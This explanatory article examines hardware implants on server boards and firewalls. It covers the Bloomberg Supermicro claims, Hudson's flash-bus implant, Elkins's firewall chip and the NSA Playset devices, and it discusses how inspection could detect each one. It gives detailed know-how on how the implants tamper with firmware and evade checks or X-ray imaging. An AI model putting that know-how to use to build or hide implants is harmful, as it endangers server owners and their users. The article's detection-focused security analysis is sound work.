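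If a part like the one in the picture were on a board, an optical comparison should find it easily. At 20 micrometres per pixel, it would cover 50 by 100 pixels in a place that is empty on a clean board. The reference would have to be the original design or a board from an unaffected factory.

Without a reference, its position might still arouse suspicion, since a radio component has no obvious purpose beside a flash chip. The solder pads would be another clue. A hardware engineer commented under Markettos's post that such a small part would not reach the pads of the empty footprint, so the attacker would have had to add visible wires or change the board's layout. Markettos assumes a changed layout, in which case the bare board would have solder pads that the original design lacks.

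A 2D X-ray could help identify the part. Hudson notes that chips look clearly different from resistors and capacitors in an X-ray. But a genuine balun has metal patterns inside its ceramic, so the inspector should also X-ray a known sample of the same part for comparison. CT would show the part's internal layers separately, but at this stage unsoldering the part and testing it would be simpler.

D'Antoine warns against searching only for a part that matches Bloomberg's description. An attacker could use a different package, which an inspector relying on that description might miss.

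### D'Antoine's X-ray teardown

Sophia d'Antoine and her colleagues at River Loop Security, a hardware security firm, took Supermicro boards apart (River Loop Security, 2018). They had no schematic from Supermicro, so they had to work out what each connection was for. They removed the cases and internal shields, read the chips' documentation, and followed the copper traces with detailed scans and electrical probes. They looked for parts with unexpected connections, especially around the management controller. In some cases they also used X-rays to follow traces inside the board and check for buried components.

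D'Antoine's slides give figures for one assessment, which they place in the Supermicro case study without naming the boards:

- about 76 components per motherboard that the team presumed to be active, and about 12 more on the network card;
- many close-up photographs of each board;
- about 500 X-ray images per board for an overview, and about 450 more for the communications ports.

The inspectors had 10 to 15 years of experience in electronics, failure analysis or related imaging. The team analysed each image twice, which makes about 1,900 readings per board. At one minute each, the readings would take nearly 32 hours, not counting time to follow up on anything unusual.

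According to Hudson, some labels printed on the board did not match the components beside them, and at least one component sat unexpectedly on a test pad. An X-ray showed that the component was an inductor, a passive part. The team found nothing malicious.

The part on the test pad is a good example of how imaging should work. It looked very much like an implant in a photograph, and inspectors might have reported it as one if an X-ray had not shown otherwise.

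The teardown is good evidence that the boards the team examined had no added active components, but weaker evidence that no chips were hidden inside other chips. According to D'Antoine's slides, an X-ray from above will not show an extra chip inside a legitimate package while the package is still on the board. A side view probably will, but only after the inspector removes the package. River Loop Security did not open any chips to examine the silicon, because none looked suspicious enough.

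The firm also cautions that clearing one board does not clear "the other ten thousand devices" from the same production line. FitzPatrick would go further and analyse every component on a server board, destroying many in the process. A board has on the order of 10 components with firmware, 100 other active chips and 1,000 passive components. He puts the cost at six or perhaps seven figures, which makes the analysis impractical for more than a few boards.

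### Appleboum's Ethernet connector

Five days after its first report, Bloomberg published a separate claim from a named source, Yossi Appleboum, co-chief executive of the security company Sepio Systems. Appleboum said he had found an implant in the Ethernet connector of a Supermicro server at a US telecom company. He could not name the telecom company because of a confidentiality agreement. In Bloomberg's description, quoted in the d'Antoine slides, the server appeared on the network as "two devices in one".

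Axios' *Bloomberg* (2018) judged that this gave the first report some general support, as another sign of espionage involving Supermicro systems. But it did not show that the first implant existed, and it depended on one person, whose secrecy about the company made the claim hard to verify. Appleboum objected to how Bloomberg had used his account. In ServeTheHome's *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro*, he said he had seen similar tampering in equipment from several large American brands. His "educated guess" was that most of it happened after manufacture, and he thought Supermicro was innocent. His company sells protection against such attacks, so he had an interest in the threat being widespread, but he gained nothing by defending Supermicro.

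The NSA's FIREWALK shows that an implant in a network socket is realistic, but the physical evidence in this case is thin. According to DV Hardware, Appleboum said a key sign of the implant was the connector's metal sides, used instead of the usual plastic to carry heat away from the chip. Metal sides are weak evidence, because many ordinary network sockets have metal shields against interference. Hudson, like Wood, thinks that people who report odd hardware in these sockets have most likely found the normal transformers.

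If Appleboum was right, an X-ray of the connector should have shown a chip beside the transformers, but he published no such image. Altered firmware could also have caused the unusual network behaviour, and Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, thought that would make more sense. An X-ray would be the quickest way to tell these explanations apart, because finding only transformers in the connector would leave firmware as the more likely cause.

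### Factory checks that a buried chip would have to pass

A chip between the board's layers is the most dramatic of Bloomberg's claims and the least plausible. Some manufacturers do embed components in boards, so it is not physically impossible. But the attacker would have to get it through several stages of production. Hudson visited a board factory in Guangzhou, which was not one of Supermicro's, and describes what each stage would involve:

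| Stage | What the attacker would have to do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling and plating | Change the drill files if the chip needs new holes | Automated optical inspection of the bare layer against the design file |
| Etching the copper | Change the pattern if the chip needs new traces | The same optical inspection |
| Pressing the layers together | Place and connect a chip where staff normally install no components | Unfamiliar tools and parts in the workroom |
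| Electrical testing | Leave the measured connections unchanged, or alter the test | Probes that check for missing connections and short circuits |

Optical inspection is much more effective while each layer is still exposed than on a finished board. But it compares the layer with a design file, so if the attacker has altered the file the factory uses, the machine will pass the altered layer. In Bloomberg's account, as Mehta and colleagues retell it, people posing as representatives of Supermicro or the government bribed or threatened factory managers into changing the designs. An attacker with that much influence might also be able to change the test files.

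Supermicro (2018) wrote in a letter to customers that it checks every layer of every board and occasionally runs X-ray scans. Each contractor has only part of the design, so an unauthorised change would not match the other parts. Supermicro employees on site with its assembly contractors could catch someone adding a part to the surface, but a buried chip would already be inside the board when the board arrived.

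Supermicro also argued that an outsider could not make an implant communicate with the management controller without the secret board design. Hudson disagrees, because the flash chips are standard parts with public data sheets that explain how they communicate. The factory checks are a better argument than secrecy, at least for buried chips.

A photograph of a finished board would not show an implant buried between its layers. Hudson writes that an X-ray would detect any such implant, but the silicon itself could be very faint. At 100 keV, a silicon chip 0.1 mm thick absorbs about 0.4% of the beam, while an ordinary copper trace 0.035 mm thick absorbs about 1.4%. The chip's metal connections would therefore be easier to find in a 2D X-ray than the chip, and comparing them with the board's design would show that they were not part of it. CT could isolate the layer containing the connections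 and show where they led.

A buried chip would also be a poor choice for a spy who wanted to avoid discovery. Hudson argues that a covert operation should be concealed, contained to its target and easy to blame on someone else. A factory usually doesn't know which customer will get each board, so altered boards could reach people who might examine them. Anyone who found a chip between the layers would know it was added at the factory. Interdiction avoids both problems, so Hudson considers it a much better way to install implants.

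### An academic survey that retold the story as fact

Even so, the allegations entered the research literature with few caveats. Mehta and colleagues open their 2020 survey with a long account of the "Big Hack", the title of Bloomberg's article. They attribute some of it to Bloomberg and mention the denials, but elsewhere they write as if the attack had certainly happened. They caption the magazine's illustration as the microchip that infiltrated almost 30 US companies. They also write that the government had "conclusive evidence" and that the attack was fortunately discovered relatively early.

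Their account lists Supermicro's removal from Nasdaq among the events that came "later", but dates it to 23 August 2018, six weeks before Bloomberg published the story. Nasdaq removed the company because it had failed to file required reports, so the removal is not evidence for the allegations.

The survey's discussion of imaging methods is useful whether or not the attack happened. But its account of the attack relies on Bloomberg's article, so it is not independent evidence.

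The survey comes mainly from a University of Florida institute that develops inspection technology. Its co-author Mark Tehranipoor, the institute's director, said soon after the first report that the group's system "could have identified this part in a matter of seconds to minutes" (University of Florida, 2018). The system combines optical scans, microscopy and X-rays. That speed is believable for an extra part on the surface if there is a good reference image. It is much less believable for a chip between the layers, because the survey reports that X-ray imaging takes hours. Tehranipoor had no specimen of the chip that Bloomberg described, so he could not test the system on it.

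## A working implant on the management controller's flash bus

Two months after Bloomberg's report about Supermicro, Trammell Hudson presented a working implant for a Supermicro board's management controller at the December 2018 Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Germany. He had no inside knowledge of the alleged attack and wanted to see whether something like it was technically possible. His implant replaces one small resistor and alters data on its way to the controller. It is good public evidence that such a small change to a server board can be enough to tamper with that data, although his device was larger than the resistor and usually failed.

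The controller reads its firmware from a flash chip when it starts. On this board, the data line from the chip to the controller runs through an 0603 resistor. Designers often put a resistor in a fast signal line to reduce ringing. All the firmware passes through this resistor, which makes it a good place for an implant. Replacing the resistor with an implant also leaves the part count unchanged, whereas the chip in Bloomberg's pictures sat on a footprint that should have been empty.

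### Two contacts instead of six

A device on the flash bus normally needs six connections. Two supply power and ground, and a third carries the clock signal that marks the timing of each bit. The controller uses a fourth to select the chip and a fifth to send it commands and addresses. The chip sends its data over the sixth. A part in the resistor's place interrupts this last wire and has no access to the other five.

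Without a power connection, the implant has to run on the small current in the data signal. *Modchips of the State*, the annotated text of the talk, compares this to the chips in contactless cards, which draw power from the card reader's radio field and store enough charge to get through short gaps. Hudson gives no figure for the power available. A reader of Light Blue Touchpaper noted that the data sheet of a suitable flash chip specifies its output voltage at a current of 100 microamps. At 3.3 volts, that comes to a third of a milliwatt, although the chip can probably supply more. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a survey of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, agrees that powering such a part would be tricky.

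The timing is easier to recover. A single 1 between two 0s lasts one clock cycle, so the shortest pulse in the data gives the clock speed. In practice, the speed also falls within a fairly small range. The controller's requests travel on another wire, so the implant must identify which part of the flash chip the controller is reading from the data alone.

The tightest limit is on what the implant can change. All it can do is disconnect the wire for the length of a bit, and the controller reads a disconnected wire as 0. If the switch counts as 1 when closed and 0 when open, then

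received bit = stored bit × switch.

A stored 1 can therefore become a 0, but a stored 0 always stays a 0.

### Why empty memory was enough

For most of the flash chip's contents, this limit rules out any useful change. Compressed data is roughly half 1s and half 0s in no obvious order. If the attacker's message is also an even mix, a bit fails whenever the message needs a 1 and the chip holds a 0, which happens a quarter of the time. A message of 100 bytes has 800 bits, so the chance that it fits at any given place is

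(3/4)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The kernel (the core of the controller's operating system) and the main file system are both compressed, so they contain a mix of 1s and 0s. The kernel also has a checksum, which would expose a random change. The bootloader, the first code to run, also contains a mix of 1s and 0s, and some controllers check its signature.

Unused flash memory is different because it contains only 1s. Erasing a block sets every bit to 1, and writing can only turn 1s into 0s. The implant has the same limitation, but from a stretch of 1s it can form any data it needs by clearing the right bits as they pass.

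According to Hudson, the area that stores the controller's settings is about 3 MB and mostly empty. Its file system has distinctive markers, and the controller reads it mostly from start to finish, so the implant can keep track of which part is being read. The implant turns part of an empty stretch into a short script that replaces one of the network settings files, which the controller runs during its normal start-up. Hudson's script only printed a message, but that proved the controller had run code that was not stored in the flash chip.

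### One start in eight, or one in eighty

Hudson told the audience that the hardware worked about one time in eight, and that a version in an emulator (software that imitates the management controller) worked about two times in three. He used the emulator for the demonstration on stage because he had not brought a Supermicro board.

He later lowered both figures in *Modchips of the State*, writing that the emulated version works about one time in two and the real one "more like 1 in 80". He doesn't give the number of trials behind any of these rates. The real implant did work a few times, so the demonstration is still valid, but the implant is much less reliable than people who only watched the talk would think.

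The tenfold difference matters because a management controller restarts rarely. If each start is an independent attempt, an implant that works one time in eight has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within 23 starts. An implant that works one time in 80 needs 239 starts for the same chance, and a server that loses power twice a year might never restart that many times.

Hudson blames the failures on his limited skill in electronics and considers reliability a simple matter of engineering. Timing is one plausible cause, because the implant has to place its data in a long run of 1s, where there are no signal changes to check its clock against. Over a 100-byte script, a clock speed error of about 0.06% would put the last bits half a cycle off.

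A failed attempt usually doesn't crash the controller, which Hudson thought would help to conceal the implant. The implant would also be hard to detect by its behaviour, because someone who recorded ten starts of a machine with an implant that succeeds one time in 80 would have only about a 12% chance of seeing it succeed. Imaging doesn't have this problem because the part is on the board whether or not an attempt succeeds.

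### What a check of the flash chip misses

The usual test for altered firmware is to read out the flash chip and compare its contents with a known good copy. Hudson's implant passes this test because it doesn't alter the chip's contents. It also stays inactive during the test, because a separate reading device reads the memory in a different pattern than the controller does at startup.

Some high-security sites replace the flash chips with ones they have programmed themselves. This would not remove the implant, which sits on the board in place of a resistor, but it might stop the implant from working if the new firmware had a very different layout.

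Tampering in the settings area is also hard to recognize. When River Loop Security compared the memory of Supermicro boards with published firmware, the two often differed for innocent reasons, such as stored configuration data. An auditor who expects differences there may not investigate each one.

Recording the bus while the machine starts can reveal the implant, but only on the controller's side of the resistor, because the data at the flash chip is still unaltered. *Modchips of the State* therefore recommends connecting the recorder to the controller's own contacts, which are hidden under the chip and hard to reach. An audience member had suggested a simpler test, measuring the voltage across the resistor, and Hudson agreed that this voltage would change from time to time. The controller's end of the resistor is on the same wire as the controller's contact, so a tester should be able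 to record the altered data there without reaching under the chip. The tester would still have to suspect that particular resistor and record a start in which the implant is active.

In-circuit testing, another electrical test used in factories, might help. As Mehta and colleagues describe it, probes touch points all over the board and measure resistance, capacitance and other values to confirm that each part is correct. An implant that did not reproduce the resistor's value would fail. The equipment costs $20,000 or more and usually needs a separate setup for each board design, so the test is more realistic for a manufacturer than for a server owner.

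### Easier routes to the same controller

An attacker might choose an easier method. In an analysis published by the security company NCC Group in October 2018, Rob Wood considers it easiest to change the firmware in the flash chip, which needs no implant but leaves evidence for anyone who reads the chip. An attacker could also install an outdated version with known flaws and later plausibly claim that it was an oversight, but they would still have to get into the management network to use the flaws.

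Wood then describes a small microcontroller on the flash bus that, like Hudson's implant, alters selected data on its way to the management controller. But this one has proper connections for power and the bus, so it can turn 0s into 1s and doesn't depend on finding empty memory. NCC Group had already built a similar device, TPM Genie, for the wires to a computer's security chip.

These extra connections make an interposer easier to find, because they need visible wires on a finished board or new copper tracks on a redesigned one. Hudson accepted the limits of two contacts so that he had to replace only one part. He told the audience that someone with a suitable soldering iron could make the swap in seconds.

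*Hello Again* (2026), a study of attacks on the PIN login of Windows laptops, describes a more recent interposer. The researchers removed the flash chip and put a separate circuit board between it and the controller. The board was a laboratory tool, so they had no reason to make it small, and it was not disguised. It could reach all the bus's wires and had its own power, but the first version could not alter commands reliably at the normal bus speed of a Framework laptop, because the signals degraded and arrived at the wrong time. The researchers' difficulty still suggests that Hudson's "simple matter of engineering" is harder than it sounds, at least on a fast bus.

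Hudson also found a much easier route. Once the controller has started, anyone who connects to its serial port, a simple connection for debugging, can press Enter and get a command line with full control, without a password. He had not located the port's pins on the Supermicro board, but he found them on another large manufacturer's server board, which had the same weakness. An implant on the serial port would need no tricks with timing or power, so an inspector should check for parts there as well as on the flash bus.

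Wood and Hudson disagree about whether a company would notice the resulting network traffic. Wood thinks any large organisation with a good security programme would immediately catch an infected controller contacting the attackers, unless the implant lay dormant. Hudson points out that the controller can instead alter the main processor's firmware, and malicious code there could pass data out through a customer's ordinary traffic. Hudson has the better argument for a cloud provider, whose customers send traffic to many different addresses.

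### Whether verified boot would stop it

In verified boot, a processor checks a digital signature on its firmware and does not run altered code. Few management controllers had this in 2018. According to Wood, HP had introduced it with its fifth generation of controllers, iLO5. Dell's iDRAC6 seemed to use only checksums, which an attacker can recalculate, and ASPEED, which makes the controller chips on Supermicro boards, had no verified boot.

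Protection has improved unevenly since then. Supermicro's newer controllers check their firmware, but Binarly bypassed a fix for those checks, and *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports a second flaw that allowed the same sort of attack. An attacker who can use such flaws doesn't need an implant. In 2024, Harrison and colleagues hoped that typical controllers had become more secure since Hudson's talk, but said they had not checked.

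They are confident that checking signatures would prevent an implant from modifying firmware, no matter where the implant is or how small it is. When an audience member asked Hudson whether signatures would solve the problem, he answered that his attack would work just as well on a controller with signed firmware. The manufacturer can sign the kernel and the main file system, but not the settings, because each customer has to be able to change them.

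The two sides are partly describing different attacks. Harrison and colleagues describe an implant that alters a jump instruction in the firmware to send the processor to new code in an empty area. A signature check would catch that change. Hudson's demonstration implant leaves the signed code alone and adds a script to the settings area, so the firmware would still pass a check of the manufacturer's signature.

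A controller could still defend itself by never running code from the settings area, or by protecting the settings with a secret key of its own. It would use the key to compute a short authentication code whenever it saves the settings, then check the code when it reads them back. Harrison and colleagues recommend this kind of check in general, but their history of the Xbox 360 describes a case where it failed. Microsoft could not use its usual signature for some data that differed between consoles, so it protected that data with a code based on each console's secret key. The console compared the stored code with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first mismatch. Attackers measured how long each comparison took and worked out the correct code within a day.

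Where the firmware is checked also matters. Wood warns that some devices read the flash chip twice, once to verify the firmware and again to run it. An implant on the bus can let the genuine data through the first time and replace it the second time, and NCC Group has built tools that do this. A separate security chip, such as Google's Titan, which validates the flash contents before the machine starts, could have a similar weakness. If such a chip read the flash over its own wires and the implant were on the wire to the controller, the chip would approve clean data that the controller never received. The safest design is for the controller to copy the firmware into its own internal memory, check that copy and run it.

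Harrison and colleagues criticise inspection research for concentrating on attacks that signatures could already prevent. This is fair advice for board designers, but owners still have reasons to inspect their boards. They usually can't add verified boot to a server whose controller lacks it, and a signature check that blocks an implant doesn't necessarily reveal that one is there.

### The prototype and the resistor-sized version

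Hudson's prototype fits onto the board in place of the resistor, with a small FPGA attached beside it. An ordinary photograph taken with the server's lid off would show it clearly, unless a card or cover blocked the view. In a 2D X-ray, the FPGA's package and metal connections would appear where the reference image shows only a resistor. An inspector would not need CT to find it.

Hudson did not build the version an attacker would want to use, though he thinks a processor powerful enough for the job would fit inside an 0603 part. Any judgement about how that version would look in an image is therefore a prediction.

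In an optical image, the implant could look the same as the resistor it replaces. An 0603 resistor usually has a dark top, often with a printed number, and a shiny metal cap at each end, all of which are easy to copy. Two remelted solder joints or a difference in lettering might reveal the swap, but both can also have innocent causes. d'Antoine uses this swap as an example of why detection is hard.

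### Silicon and ceramic in an X-ray

*Modchips of the State* makes a stronger claim for X-rays, that they would detect any active component disguised as a passive one. But the X-ray image Hudson gives as evidence shows a chip in a normal eight-legged package. The chip stands out mostly because of the metal frame that connects the silicon to the legs, and a chip in a resistor's body would not have that frame.

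The body of a real resistor is a block of alumina, a white ceramic, with a very thin resistive film on top. Alumina and silicon absorb X-rays to a similar degree. At 100 keV, μ is about 0.64 per centimetre for alumina and 0.43 for silicon. For a body 0.45 mm thick, the shares of the beam that they absorb are

alumina: 1 − exp(−0.64 × 0.045) ≈ 2.8%,

silicon: 1 − exp(−0.43 × 0.045) ≈ 1.9%.

The difference is less than one percentage point. A single copper trace under the part absorbs 1.4%, so it could easily hide the difference in an image of an assembled board. Subtracting a reference image would remove the trace, but genuine resistors also vary, and one that is 0.1 mm thicker than another absorbs about 0.6% more of the beam. Lower-energy X-rays don't help much, because at 50 keV both materials absorb more and the difference is even smaller.

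An inspector has a better chance of finding the metal that connects the chip to the end caps. A real resistor has no wires or solder balls between its caps. Some of the parts that a disguised chip might contain are much easier to see than the silicon:

| Material in the beam | Thickness | Share absorbed at 100 keV |
|---|---|---|
| Gold connecting wire | 0.025 mm | 22% |
| Ceramic capacitor (barium titanate) | 0.2 mm | 15% |
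| Tin solder ball | 0.1 mm | 11% |
| Aluminium connecting wire | 0.025 mm | 0.1% |

The table includes the capacitor because an implant that draws its power from the data signal has to store charge. A separate ceramic capacitor would appear as a dark block in a body that should be almost uniformly pale. A designer could avoid this by storing the charge in the silicon itself, but the silicon would hold much less.

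The X-ray specialists in d'Antoine's slides worked in much the same way, concentrating on wires, bonds, solder balls and interrupted tracks. According to the slides, the method requires removing components.

Aluminium wires would defeat this approach, as a German experiment suggests. In *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), the microelectronics institute IHP describes its study for Germany's information security agency. The researchers hid chips under coils and capacitors on a laptop's main board. The chips were barely noticeable under a microscope or even in an X-ray, because of the many layers of metal. Solder points and additional tracks could reveal them, but chips with aluminium connections were almost invisible. A chip under a coil has more metal around it than one inside a resistor, so Hudson's design may be somewhat easier to detect than these results suggest.

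CT is better at telling the two materials apart because it measures μ at each point. Silicon's value is about a third lower than alumina's, a much larger difference than in the 2D image. A scan of one 0603 part needs only about 4.6 million cells if each is 5 micrometres wide. The metal caps and solder would cause some false streaks, so the middle of the part would give the most reliable reading. Unsoldering the part first would avoid most of the interference from the board.

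Doing this for all of the roughly 1,000 passive components on a server board would be impractical. But only a few of them are on the wires between the controller and its flash chip, and an inspector who knows about Hudson's implant can start with those. Once such a resistor is off the board, breaking it open may be the simplest check, since a new one costs about a cent.

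## Low-cost implants on firewalls, debug ports and network cards

Hudson noted that a serial port would be an easier target than the flash bus. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins attacked the serial port on a Cisco ASA 5505, a small office firewall, with a cheap chip that anyone can order online. Other researchers have built implants for debug ports, expansion slots and network cards from parts that are almost as cheap. Their devices are good evidence that a working implant takes little money or skill to build, but much weaker evidence about how easily one can be hidden, because most of the builders did not try to hide them.

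### Elkins's chip on a firewall's serial port

Elkins took an ATtiny85, a common microcontroller (a very small computer on one chip), from a $2 hobby board and soldered it to the firewall's main board, just in front of the serial port. Schneier (2019), in *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer*, lists a hot-air soldering tool at $150 and a microscope at $40. The total is about $192, but the tools are reusable, so each further firewall would cost only about $2 in parts. The chip needed no special rewiring, according to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*.

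When the firewall starts, the chip sends the commands an administrator would type from a laptop plugged into the serial port. Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* explains that the chip triggers the password recovery feature and creates a new administrator account, which an attacker can use to allow remote access. Elkins, in *Demo of a Nation-State-Style Chipping Attack on Cisco Firewalls*, describes a version that also opens a port to the internet and sends the attacker a ping. If the owner reconfigures the firewall or reinstalls its software, the chip makes the same changes again.

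Sophos News is wrong to call such chips "impossible to see" inside equipment. The ATtiny85 is 5 mm square, about 20 times the area of an 0603 part, and anyone who opened the case could see it without a magnifier. At 20 micrometres per pixel, it would fill 250 by 250 pixels. Recognising it as an implant is harder, because it has eight legs, like a typical firmware flash chip, and small black chips are normal on a firewall's board.

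Elkins, whom Schneier quotes, says most IT administrators likely wouldn't notice the alteration. This estimate is untested, but it is easy to believe because administrators rarely open a firewall and few would know which chips belong in it. They are more likely to notice the extra account in the settings, or the ping in a traffic log from another machine.

According to Boing Boing's *Proof-of-concept supply-chain poisoning* (2019), Elkins deliberately made the implant easier to find to make it easier to present. He could have hidden the chip inside a radio-shielding can, a thin metal cover over some of the circuits on many boards. He could also have used a smaller chip, though it would have been harder to program.

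The can would hide the chip from a photograph, unless the inspector took it off, but not from an X-ray. At 100 keV, a steel cover 0.2 mm thick absorbs about 6% of the beam, evenly across its top. If the metal frame inside the chip's package is copper of the same thickness, it absorbs about another 8%, in a distinctive pattern that a reference image of a clean firewall would not have. A smaller chip would make a smaller pattern, but it would still need metal connections to power, ground and the serial line. CT would be useful only if parts on the other side of the board overlapped the chip.

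### SOLDERPEEK and the NSA Playset

After the NSA's catalogue leaked, a group of hardware hackers started the NSA Playset, a project to build public versions of the devices in it. Ossmann (2014), the project's founder, lists five talks about it at that year's DEF CON, a hacker conference. In one of them, Josh Datko and Teddy Reed re-created WAGONBED, the server implant that used the I2C sensor bus. DEF CON's *NSA Playset* (2014) describes their device, CHUCKWAGON, as an adapter that connects the bus to a small computer such as a BeagleBone. A BeagleBone is about the size of a credit card, so an inspector who opened the server would be very unlikely to miss it.

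A year later, Joe FitzPatrick and Matt King presented a version of FLUXBABBITT, the catalogue's implant for the JTAG port. Their talk, *NSA Playset*, introduced a circuit called SOLDERPEEK and the code that runs on it, SAVIORBURST, which does the job of the NSA's GODSURGE. SOLDERPEEK uses a microcontroller that is also sold on complete hobby boards for under $5. The NSA charged $500 for FLUXBABBITT, though that included installation.

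SOLDERPEEK plays back a fixed list of debugging commands. In one demonstration, on a board with an Intel Quark processor, it altered the login program in memory so that the next user logged in without a password. Harrison and colleagues report that the same approach has also changed file permissions in Linux and the outputs of an industrial controller. They add that manufacturers can permanently disable the JTAG port on most microprocessors, which would stop all of these attacks.

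The implant gets no feedback from the processor, so FitzPatrick and King had to know in advance exactly where in memory the login program would be. A software update could move the program, and the attack would then probably fail until someone changed the commands. Software updates are less likely to break Elkins's chip because it uses the same recovery feature an administrator would use.

The demonstration board already had a connector on its JTAG port, which made installation quick. On a server whose JTAG footprint is normally empty, an X-ray would reveal an implant's solder in the holes. An inspector loses that clue if the factory fitted a connector, because the holes already contain solder and plugging in a device doesn't change the joints. The device would still be easy to see in an optical comparison, and an X-ray would show its chip where the reference board has only a connector.

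### FitzPatrick's five implants

A year later, FitzPatrick described five implants in *The Tao of Hardware, The Te of Implants* and argued that anyone with basic electronics skills could make them. Two are for programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that switch valves and machinery.

| Host | Where the implant connects | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board with an Intel Quark processor | JTAG port | SOLDERPEEK | Login without a password |
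| Router | Internal expansion slot | SLOTSCREAMER, a card with a $15 chip | Changes to the operating system in memory |
| Siemens industrial controller | Wires to a board inside the case | $2 microcontroller board and $1 radio | An attacker can switch an output by radio |
| Phoenix Contact industrial controller | JTAG pads beside the expansion socket | SOLDERPEEK inside a blank cover | An output switches on by itself |
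| Computer with a USB-C port | USB-C port | $20 display adapter | The adapter can act as a keyboard or disk |

FitzPatrick's paper gives the cost of each implant as "only a few dollars". His slides, *The Tao of Hardware & The Te of Implants* (2016), give a wider range, with the most expensive costing 15 times as much as the cheapest. According to the slides, each weighs less than an ounce (28 g).

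The SLOTSCREAMER card gets access to a router's memory by identifying itself as a disk controller. The router in the demonstration accepted the card because the router's software included drivers for several such devices. The card is in plain view once the case is open, and an inspector should wonder why a router needs a disk controller. An attacking computer controlled the card over a USB cable, which would also be visible, although FitzPatrick writes that a small processor on the card could do this instead.

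Neither alteration to the industrial controllers leaves a trace in their software. On the Siemens model, the implant changes the signal after it leaves the processor. The case looks unchanged from the outside, but a photograph of the inside would show two extra boards and some loose wires.

The Phoenix Contact implant is the best hidden of the five. The controller comes with a plastic cover over its expansion socket, and FitzPatrick put the electronics inside such a cover, with spring-loaded pins that press against the JTAG pads. He could fit it while the controller was running. An inspector who took off the cover to photograph the board would remove the implant with it, leaving no solder or wires behind. A 2D X-ray of the complete controller would reveal the implant at once, because the cover should contain only plastic. As with the typewriters in Moscow, inspectors need to image parts that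 should not contain electronics.

The display adapter is different because FitzPatrick added no hardware to it. Its USB chip accepts new firmware through the connector, so the case can stay closed. The implant is therefore only firmware, which imaging cannot detect.

### A second user of the network card

Nicolas Oberli of the Swiss company Kudelski Security wanted to test Appleboum's claim that an implant could make a server appear on the network as two devices. He had no server board with a management controller, so he bought an Intel network card with a chip that several server boards also use. The company's *Build Your Own Hardware Implant* (2018) describes the result.

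A management controller often shares the server's network connection, sometimes through the management bus, a two-wire link to the network chip that is closely related to I2C. Whoever controls this bus can send and receive network traffic without going through the main processor. Oberli connected a development board to the bus through a row of pins on the card. He then sent packets that the host did not detect and received packets that the network chip did not pass to the host. He also copied a network-management request while letting the original reach the host, which answered it as usual.

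The connection runs at about 100 kilobits per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of a gigabit link. One full-size packet of 1,500 bytes takes about 0.12 seconds, so an implant would have to pick out a few packets and ignore the rest. It could copy only incoming network traffic, and on some boards it would have no route to the operating system. Kudelski Security concludes that the method is somewhat inefficient for the effort involved. For a full takeover, it considers altered management controller code the better option because that leaves nothing visible on the board.

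Even a casual look would reveal Oberli's setup, because a separate board hangs off the card on wires. Kudelski Security suggests that an ATtiny85, the chip Elkins later used, could do the same job with four connections. The ATtiny85 is about the size of the small memory chip that stores the card's settings. Hackaday points out that an attacker would still have to add it to the card inconspicuously. An optical comparison would find an extra chip of that size on the surface, and a 2D X-ray would show the metal frame inside it.

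Oberli also had to change the card's stored settings to turn on its management bus, which was switched off when the card arrived. No image could show this change, but an inspector who read out that memory and compared it with a clean card's would find it. The change would probably not be needed on a server whose management controller already uses the bus, because the manufacturer would have switched it on.

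One Hackaday reader proposed using an implant to replace the part that protects the bus from static electricity, because that part already connects to power, ground and both signal wires. Nobody has reported building this. If it worked, an inspector would need to compare the implant's X-ray with that of a genuine part to detect the swap.

### Cheap to build, expensive to hide

Criminals already use cheap implants. When Fisher asked in the interview *Joe FitzPatrick* whether anyone outside the intelligence agencies could make such devices, FitzPatrick gave the example of card skimmers in petrol pumps and cash machines. They contain about $5 worth of hardware, and an unskilled worker can install one in 30 seconds. The installer does not need to understand the circuit, because someone else designed it.

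Elkins, quoted by Boing Boing, concludes from his own project that organisations with budgets in the hundreds of millions must have been making such implants for some time. This is a reasonable guess about their ability, but it is not evidence that anyone has put such chips in firewalls. These organisations can also use other methods, and Sophos News lists stolen passwords and software flaws among the easier ways in. Elkins's method requires someone to solder a chip into every firewall, and Securing Hardware describes altering 10,000 systems this way as primarily a staffing problem rather than a technical one.

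Hiding an implant costs far more than making one work. d'Antoine cites estimates by Andrew Huang, the engineer who scanned his laptop's Ethernet jacks. Huang estimated that an implant with a bare chip wired into a package would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars, and one in a package barely larger than the silicon would cost several hundred thousand. Even $10,000 is about 50 times what Elkins spent. A government could easily afford either of these, but a careful comparison should find the chip in the $200 implant that made headlines.

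None of these demonstrations included a comparison with a golden reference. Such a comparison should easily reveal an added chip or a board on a connector, so these devices are poor test cases for inspection software. A program that caught all of them could still miss a well-disguised substitute. Harrison and colleagues complain that researchers usually report which examples their method detected, and that these differ from team to team. They want measurements of how closely a malicious chip could match a genuine one under a camera or X-ray.

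### Checking every chip against the parts list

Elkins's chip looks ordinary, so an administrator who glances inside the firewall is unlikely to notice it. An inspector who checks each part's position and markings against the manufacturer's parts list can find the chip because it has no entry there.

Checking for implants like these can be fairly quick because they all use ordinary chips, so the inspector can leave the resistors and capacitors until later. River Loop Security counted about 76 active components on a server motherboard, and checking them at a minute each would take about an hour and a quarter. This shortcut would miss Hudson's implant, which replaces a resistor. The inspector also has to look under shielding cans and inside covers, because a list of the main board's components will not include anything hidden in a plastic blank.

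Parts lists rarely match the board exactly. FitzPatrick (2018), in *A Measured Response to a Grain of Rice*, warns that engineering changes and revisions guarantee differences between a real board and the best available schematics. Factories also correct mistakes by hand, sometimes with an extra part or a wire. In a 2017 message that he later published on Securing Hardware, FitzPatrick suggested disguising an implant as one of these repairs. A parts-list check would flag it, but an inspector who had already seen several genuine repairs might accept it as another. Only the manufacturer's record of changes to that unit could show whether the repair was genuine.

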